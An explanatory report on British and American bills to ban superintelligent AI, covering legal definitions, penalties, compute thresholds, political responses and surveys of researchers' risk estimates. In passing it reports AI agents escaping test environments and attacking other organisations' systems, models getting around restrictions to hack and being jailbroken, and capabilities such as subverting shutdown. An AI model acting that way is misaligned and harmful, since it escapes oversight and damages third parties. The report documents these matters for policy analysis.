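The draft also punishes recklessness. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to write software and unintentionally makes it much better at breaking into networks. If prosecutors prove the improvement, the court presumes there was a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. It then asks whether the laboratory failed to consider that risk, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would not have. If the laboratory also broke a rule on precautions, and the breach was connected to the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

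The court must consider any additional precautions the laboratory took to prevent superintelligence, but precautions meant to manage the risks of having it do not count. Filtering hacking manuals out of the training data would therefore help the laboratory in court, while years of research on keeping a superintelligent system obedient would not. This exclusion makes sense for campaigners who think nobody knows how to control superintelligence, because without it a laboratory could use its alignment research to justify carrying on. It also gives developers less reason to do such research in Britain.

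Individuals who develop, deploy or operate superintelligence could receive a life sentence. The draft applies the same penalties to anyone who intentionally engages in automated AI research. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. A company with a turnover of £36.5 billion could be fined up to £3.65 billion, plus up to £5 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the model, its training data and the hardware to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

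The draft treats anyone partly responsible for another person's offence, including junior staff, as having committed it. To escape conviction, individuals would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known they were taking part, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would have to consider seniority when sentencing, and the draft would give immunity to whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

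These offences apply only to activities in the UK. If a company in California trained a superintelligent model in Texas, the training would not break British law, but deploying or operating the model in Britain would. A company could not avoid the ban just by renting a foreign data centre, because the ban applies if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in the UK. Researchers who designed a model in London and trained it in Norway would probably be covered.

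### Could a laboratory let AI write most of its code?

Suppose a laboratory in London uses an AI to write 80% of the code for its next model, and its researchers approve the plans before each stage. Writing code for AI systems is research and development under the draft, and 80% is surely a "substantial extent". Whether the laboratory is automating AI research then depends on whether the AI acts with "material autonomy".

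The draft gives a test for this. Let I mean that the AI determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research. Let P mean that a person specified or approved those things before each material stage. The AI acts with material autonomy only if

I ∧ ¬P

or in words, if it influences the research and nobody approved its choices in advance. An AI that writes most of the code almost certainly influences the methods, so I is true. But P is true as well, because the researchers approved each stage, so the AI does not act with material autonomy. On these facts the laboratory does not commit the accelerant offence.

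However, the draft requires approval "in advance of each material stage" and doesn't define "material stage", while many programmers review code after it is written. If the AI chose and ran a hundred experiments overnight and a researcher approved them all in the morning, a prosecutor could argue that the approval came too late.

When someone approves a plan may matter more than how carefully they review it. For precursor skills, the draft disregards nominal or perfunctory human involvement, but it has no such rule for accelerants. A defence lawyer would use that difference to argue that an employee who approved all the plans without reading them had still approved them. Parliament could close this gap by applying the wording for precursor skills to accelerants too.

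The laboratory could still be committing an offence by working towards automated research, even before anyone achieves it, because the draft defines an accelerant as an objective. If the laboratory kept its researchers' approvals for now but was building tools to make them unnecessary, it would be pursuing the objective that the draft outlaws. The wording is awkward, since the offence consists of engaging in "activities falling within the description" of an objective. In section 6, the test for material autonomy also mistakenly refers to itself instead of the previous subsection. Such mistakes are easy to correct, but judges are likely to interpret a law strictly when it carries a life sentence.

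Human approval prevents the accelerant offence but does not automatically protect a laboratory against the others. A laboratory that passed the autonomy test could still be guilty of recklessness if its new model turned out to be much better at hacking.

### Two versions of the American definition

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, before its full text was public, Axios noted. The summary they published that day gave two definitions of superintelligence, and an AI had to meet only one. The first covered AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that someone could easily modify to have them. The second covered AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

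The definition had changed by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. The press release, which the Orlando Advocate published in full as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The second part of the definition now refers to destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. It no longer mentions "undermining", which is an improvement because a good propaganda system might undermine a government without being able to overthrow it. The Associated Press, which received the bill before its release, described both parts similarly in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

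The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters most. The first version would have counted AGI as superintelligence and banned it too. The second covers only systems that do better than people, even if only slightly. The 2025 statement's "significantly outperform all humans" is a much higher bar.

If there were 100 equally important domains, a system that narrowly beat people in 55 and lost in the other 45 would exceed them across most domains. The American bill would ban it, even though it would fall far short of the statement's test. The sponsors' wording also doesn't specify which people to compare the system with. A system might beat the average adult in 80 domains but the best specialist in only 10, so whether it is banned could depend on that choice.

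### The pause and the new department

The American bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose rules would end the pause. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The department, advised by a board of AI experts, would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

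People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business permanently. For a large company, that is harsher than the fine in the British bill, although the maximum prison sentence for its executives is lower than the British one.

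Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but probably less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025.

A standard approximation shows which models exceed it. If N is the number of parameters, or numerical weights, that a model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in its training, then

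training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula multiplies by six because training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone has been able to download since 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the bill's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

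Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the threshold covers some models that were more than three years old when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom publish training figures for their newest models, but those models almost certainly exceed the threshold too. The pause is on development, so it would not by itself require anyone to stop using a finished model. An efficient developer could also stay below the threshold, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3.

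### Would the American bill criminalise today's AI?

Another part of the American bill is more drastic than the pause and has no compute threshold. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system with even one of them would be banned. Using a system only inside a company would count as deployment.

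In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories have already developed. The first of the six characteristics the bill lists is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. Schlangen concedes that people could debate whether this is "greatly" accelerating research. But he points out that "greatly" does not apply to "automate" in the bill, and that the sponsors themselves said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said that models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six characteristics.

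On a narrower reading, "automate" means carrying out the whole process without people, and today's models may not qualify because laboratories still rely on human researchers. But Congress would have little reason to add "greatly accelerate" if it meant to ban only systems that replace researchers entirely, because a system can accelerate research while people remain in charge. A judge might give the sponsors' press release little weight, but it suggests what they had in mind.

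Casar's description of the bill is narrower than its text. He told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* takes to mean improvement without human input, but the characteristic listed in the bill does not mention human input. The American ban depends on what a system is capable of doing, even if nobody uses it that way. A laboratory whose staff approved every stage of its AI's work could therefore break the ban without committing the British accelerant offence, which depends on how the laboratory conducts its research.

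Two months before Schlangen's article, Sanders and Casar had in effect presented the bill's coverage of today's models as a reason to pass it. Their release listed the abilities of current models and called the situation unacceptable, and Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity of AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that Sanders and Casar expect developers to repair some models instead of destroying them. The capacity to develop new AI would be hard to remove, because a model that writes excellent software for banks can also write software for training AI.

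Schlangen also makes a weaker objection, that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Governments already punish people for possessing explosives or nerve agents before anyone is harmed, and supporters of the bill think superintelligence would leave nobody able to prosecute afterwards. But the comparison assumes that the listed traits indicate danger as reliably as a stock of explosives does. "Could lead to" is a loose standard, since many useful abilities could lead to superintelligence when combined with others.

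His stronger point is that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Including it would make little difference to a leading laboratory, which tests its models and advertises their skill at research. It could matter more to an investor who funds a laboratory, or to a university that downloads a free model, because the bill also covers funding and possession. Either might know that a model could have one of the six characteristics without being able to check.

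In November, Casar proposed a separate "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Schlangen says that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, so a narrower bill would resolve his objection only if it included a definition.

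### Does either bill include the lifting conditions?

Neither bill ties the end of its ban to broad scientific consensus or strong public buy-in. The British draft has no expiry date and gives the home secretary no power to lift the ban on superintelligence. The home secretary could revise the precautions as scientific evidence changed, but the draft requires the government to keep the four named skills and automated research on the list of precursors. A superintelligent system would remain illegal even if scientists proved they could control it, because the definition depends only on the system's power.

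In the 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders and Casar call their ban permanent, in contrast to the temporary pause. The pause can be lifted once the regulator meets an administrative condition. The regulator could meet it with weak rules that most scientists opposed, because the expert board only advises. The sponsors' summaries mention no test of public support.

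A legislature can still repeal a "permanent" ban. Landes observes that Congress would have to act again to undo the American ban, and Parliament could likewise repeal the British one. Neither would have to consult scientists or hold a referendum first. The bills are stricter than the 2025 statement because they would keep superintelligence illegal even after both of FLI's conditions had been met, unless legislators changed the law. But they are also weaker, because an ordinary vote could lift either ban while scientists remained divided and most of the public was opposed.

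## How did governments, companies and critics respond?

Neither Britain nor the United States had banned superintelligence by early December 2026, although legislators in both had introduced bills to do so. Politicians' attention to the issue grew much faster than policy changed, and much of that attention came after a summer in which AI agents from more than one company got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computer systems.

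### The first weeks

News coverage of the launch in October 2025 focused on the famous signatories. This helped FLI make opposition widely known, but it gave readers little idea of what a ban would involve.

None of the leading companies adopted the demand. The White House gave no formal response, and the closest it came was a comment by one adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Policy writers argued mainly over whether a demand without details was useful. Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander thought it was, while Dean Ball thought the missing details were the whole problem.

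On 29 October, a week after the launch, a member of the House of Lords asked what powers British ministers were considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. The minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Parallel Parliament also records that on 3 December the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan repeated her sentence word for word in answer to a different question. He committed the government to very little, adding that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, was gathering evidence on the risks and that the government would take further steps "where required".

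Labour's election manifesto pledged binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), by a Labour supporter of an international ban, proposed keeping that promise by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator.

### The House of Lords debates a ban

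The Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a debate on 8 January 2026 by asking the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK, and champion an international prohibition. Lord Goldsmith supported a prohibition "unless and until we know how it can be controlled". His condition is close to FLI's first, scientific consensus on safety, but leaves out public support. Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought human-level AI was heavily hyped. Baroness Kidron was more concerned that Britain would come to depend on American systems it could not inspect or stop using.

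Lord Leong, replying for the government, neither accepted nor rejected a ban. In Parallel Parliament's transcript (2026), he said that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and that the government was putting up to £15 million into research on keeping advanced AI controllable. He wanted to regulate most AI "at the point of use", meaning under the existing rules for each task it performs, such as deciding who gets a loan.

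Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave developers of general AI a free pass. His question mattered because a regulator who acts at the point of use can do nothing while a system is still in the laboratory, which is when FLI wants the law to apply. Leong answered that the government was still working out at what level to regulate. He personally doubted that one bill could cover everything.

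Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He argued that countries had agreed treaties in equally turbulent times, and cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98% of countries have ratified.

Several peers shared his fears but disagreed about whether a moratorium could work, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called it "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because she expected the Trump administration to stand in the way. She preferred requiring companies to report on their research and submit to audits. The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger accepted that a moratorium would be hard to agree on and even harder to enforce, but still called it "our only hope". Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor, concluded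 after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested an ethics commission on superintelligence and a consultation on legally requiring companies to let AISI test their models.

The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until developers could build wisdom, love and the habit of deliberating in community into machines, along with a safe way to shut them down. This condition would be much harder to meet than FLI's. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, hoped instead that the minister would confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

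The government's position had barely changed by 3 February, when it told the Lords that it would "legislate where necessary" but without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel first tried a narrower measure, an amendment that would have let a minister shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Eleven MPs had backed it by May 2026, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data-centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, but could have challenged a shutdown order in the High Court. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, Mondaq reports.

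On 8 September, Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law. The government refused to support the bill the same day, saying a ban was not the "right approach". But Figueiredo reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The group included members of Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

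The letter to Burnham is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier, milder campaign text, which by Sobel's count more than 125 parliamentarians had backed. About one in twenty of the two Houses' roughly 1,400 members signed the letter.

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a new AI bill and a single regulator. It wanted Parliament to prohibit uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*. Such a law could ban companies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, for example, without stopping anyone from building a superintelligent system.

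Parliament had scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November. It is unclear what happened to the bill that day. Ten Minute Rule bills usually wait behind others on the few Fridays set aside for them, and once time runs out, a single MP can block one by shouting "object". Mondaq had thought the bill unlikely to get much further without government backing, and did not expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces its new legislation, before late 2027.

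### Congress and the White House

Bernie Sanders first quoted FLI's sentence in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft bill dated 24 March. Findings give Congress's reasons for a law, so the quotation would have had no legal force. Sanders attributed the demand to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders", leaving out the generals, clergy and conservative broadcasters who had also signed.

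Sanders's bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed further laws and expressly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products, prevent job losses, protect consumers from higher electricity bills and let local communities reject a data centre, among other things. Scientific consensus is not one of the conditions for ending the moratorium. Companies could also keep pursuing superintelligence in their existing data centres.

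In September, Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. Some employees of the companies it would regulate endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), which reported both statements, gave the bill long odds because the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The House and Senate versions were both still in committee in November.

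The sponsors were also thinking about the 2028 presidential election. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives considered the ban a top priority for potential Democratic candidates, and quoted Sanders as saying that candidates had "got to start talking about it now". Gavin Newsom, the governor of California and a possible candidate, had just signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. The order was a much smaller step than a ban, but it took effect without action by Congress.

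President Trump resisted calls for greater government oversight, and his administration relied on voluntary commitments from companies. Vice President JD Vance sounded more sympathetic to the campaigners. Miotti quotes him as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But this is an appeal to the companies and poor evidence that Vance would support a law.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended leaving the decision to the companies. On 13 September he told Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. In his post, which the conservative website RedState reproduced, he argued that the companies already had commercial reasons to be careful, because they could be liable for damage and customers want predictable products. This argument is reasonable for ordinary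 accidents, but it does not answer people who expect the first failure of a superintelligent system to be irreversible, because liability only makes companies pay afterwards.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, according to Landes. Voters also decided dozens of local measures on data centres, but reports of the results conflict. Landes reports that about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot, while Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that 46 of 47 passed. Data centres were clearly unpopular on either count. But Landes points out that these voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of whether they want to ban superintelligence.

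Sanders treated the votes as an "unmistakable message" in a Senate speech on 2 December. He called AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would rather be safe than sorry. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he also said he was not an expert and was asking Congress to listen to people who were.

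Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends. Democratic majorities would make it easier to get hearings and committee votes. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

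### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly opened its annual meeting in New York the week Sanders introduced his bill. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, summarised the week for FLI. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

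None of this was a call for a ban. The 22 countries' principle resembles FLI's demand that superintelligence be controllable, but a government could accept the principle and still let a company build superintelligence if the company promised to keep control of it.

Anthony Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted practical measures. He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, hold companies and their executives liable for serious harm, bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement.

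He did not repeat the 2025 statement's call for a prohibition. His licensing rule could have much the same effect as a ban, because companies would have to guarantee control before they started work. But it would not require public consent, and regulators could apply it to systems far less capable than superintelligence. By then FLI was asking for measures that governments could start immediately, without first agreeing on what superintelligence is.

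### ControlAI's role

Some American conservatives objected to ControlAI's part in the two bills. RedState repeated a claim by the writer Sayer Ji that ControlAI had drafted Sanders's bill in London and "admitted it to TIME". But in the sentence RedState printed as proof, TIME reported that ControlAI had written the British bill and "consulted on the U.S. one".

Before the British bill was introduced in Parliament, ControlAI announced that it had written it. Its influence on the American bill is harder to establish. Miotti says ControlAI shared its own draft with congressional offices in both parties. But Sanders and Casar's bill has two important features that the British draft lacks, a compute threshold and a comparison of AI systems with people.

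Critics also attacked ControlAI's funding. RedState quoted a WIRED report that ControlAI "has the support of Jaan Tallinn", an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype. According to Ji, Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and attends its board meetings as an observer. RedState inferred that powerful AI industry lobbyists wanted the American bill, and suggested the aim might be to eliminate freely available models.

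These funding claims are second-hand, and ControlAI does not seem to have answered them directly. Even if accurate, they are weak evidence of a commercial motive. The American bill would pause Anthropic's main work and could force the company to dissolve if it broke the rules. Miotti has also publicly criticised the call from Amodei and other chief executives to pace AI development. Tallinn is one of FLI's founders, so a long-standing fear of AI would explain his support at least as well. But the connection makes FLI and ControlAI less independent of each other than they may appear.

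There is better evidence of ControlAI's influence in the House of Lords. Fairfax thanked it for helping to prepare his speech, and Hunt thanked it for its support. Baroness Ritchie said she understood from its briefings that no technical solution for controlling superintelligence was in sight. Baroness Cass dropped some quotations from her speech on 8 January because earlier speakers had used them, which suggests that peers were drawing on a small stock of material. This is ordinary lobbying, and several peers disclosed it, but the number of speeches probably overstates how many peers reached their views independently.

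### Has British policy changed?

*AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), a commentary in The Jakarta Post, argued that AI safety is becoming a matter of national security, and that this matters more than whether Parliament passes a ban. It predicted that governments would therefore become more willing to accept economic costs and less satisfied with voluntary promises.

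AI safety has become a higher priority for the British government. In late 2025 junior ministers answered questions about superintelligence with a stock sentence. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a "tipping point", and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. It would be based on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

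But Burnham relies on voluntary cooperation. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. Companies can refuse, and Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit one of its recent models to AISI for testing before release. The Manchester summit was also a year away when Burnham spoke, although he thought AI might already be approaching the point of improving itself without human direction.

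It is unclear how much the campaigns influenced his announcement. 10 Downing Street attributed his warning to conversations with AISI and the leaders of AI laboratories. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Still, the 70 MPs and peers had asked him in September to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and less than three months later he was doing so. He may have planned to do this anyway. His four guardrails do not include a ban on superintelligence.

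## What would count as broad scientific consensus on safety?

The 2025 statement would keep superintelligence illegal at least until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably". To apply this condition, a government would have to decide exactly what scientists must agree on, which scientists to ask, how many of them must agree, and who announces the result. FLI specified none of this, and surveys of AI researchers show that the result depends heavily on these choices.

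### What scientists would have to agree on

The word "will" makes the condition partly a forecast of how developers will behave. Lifting the ban would normally free all developers at once, so the forecast has to include careless ones.

Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a method of controlling superintelligence works. If it does, she is 90% sure that the leading laboratory will follow it, and if that happens too, she is 80% sure that nobody else will build a system carelessly. Her confidence that everything will go well is

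0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.68

She has few doubts about the engineering but still sees roughly a one-in-three chance of failure.

A machine-learning researcher is well placed to judge the first of the three figures. The other two depend on budgets, rivalry and law enforcement, which inspectors and economists may understand better. Lawmakers could split the condition, so that scientists judge the method and regulators judge the companies. That would be easier to apply, but scientists would then agree only that superintelligence *can* be built safely, which is the milder wording in the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

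### How climate scientists reached consensus

One way to measure scientific consensus is to count papers, as climate researchers have done. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers. About two-thirds took no position on whether people were causing global warming, and 97% of the rest agreed that they were. The famous 97% therefore amounts to about a third of all the papers.

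The other model is an assessment panel. Scientists working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judge the strength of the evidence in the literature instead of counting papers. Outside experts review their drafts, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. The scientists also use defined terms for likelihood, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate, and it took another 26 years to call human influence unequivocal.

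Superintelligence is a harder case because none exists to study. Climate scientists had temperature records from a planet that was already warming, but a count of AI papers would cover only experiments on weaker systems and arguments about stronger ones. FLI also wants scientists to agree that developers have dealt with a danger, which takes far more evidence than agreeing, as climate scientists did, that one exists. If n independent trials produce no failures, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000, Tegmark's figure for nuclear reactors, would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Nobody could run that many trials of a superintelligence, and if the signatories are right about the danger, the first failure could make further trials impossible.

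The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and staff at the UK's AISI and the Mila institute in Quebec run its secretariat. It synthesizes existing research and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or of the governments that supported it. It therefore doesn't commit anyone to a verdict the way an IPCC summary does. If governments used it to decide whether to lift a ban, companies could also object that its chair had signed the call for one.

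The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that no existing technique gave quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI. It also reported that its contributors still disagreed about the capabilities and risks of such AI, and about how to reduce those risks.

### What AI researchers think

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is a large recent survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

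AI Impacts asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

Some researchers distrust these surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others who share his view also decline, the published estimates will be too high. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied to critics in general that people underestimated how robust the results were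 because they misunderstood the method. In 2023, the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording of the question, but even the lower figure is too large to dismiss as a fringe.

The choice of experts matters more than the wording. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so a panel of only safety researchers would lean towards pessimism. Drawing the panel from all of machine learning would bring in many people who have never studied the problem. AI Impacts' sample probably also has too few researchers from the frontier companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

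Other surveys used different questions, and their percentages are easy to confuse:

- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless developers add more safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. But "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths *or* more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.
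- The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible, and 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 6% thought superintelligence already existed, so respondents plainly did not all mean the same thing by the word.
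- Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a figure, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

Researchers are also divided over what to do. AI Impacts asked them which pace of development would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two samples differ too much to show that opinion has changed.

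None of these results shows what share of researchers think superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably. An estimate of overall risk mixes that judgement with a forecast of whether anyone will build it. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems,

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built)

A researcher who thinks superintelligence has a 2% chance of ever existing, and a 50% chance of ending in disaster if it does, will report a risk of 1%. She looks like an optimist in the survey, but she would vote against lifting the ban. A low estimate may also assume that governments will step in, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. FLI's condition concerns only the chance of disaster if superintelligence is built, so a useful survey would have to ask about that separately.

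### The main camps

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes human extinction is the most likely outcome if companies build superintelligence. Scher and others at the institute argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, because they have not solved much easier problems. For example, users can still "jailbreak" today's best models by writing inputs that get them to produce output their developers tried to prevent.

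A larger group of prominent researchers considers disaster quite possible but does not call it the most likely outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he thinks the risk from current models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as quoted by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

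Geoffrey Hinton finds a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These percentages are personal judgements, not measured frequencies, so agreement on a number would not by itself amount to scientific knowledge.

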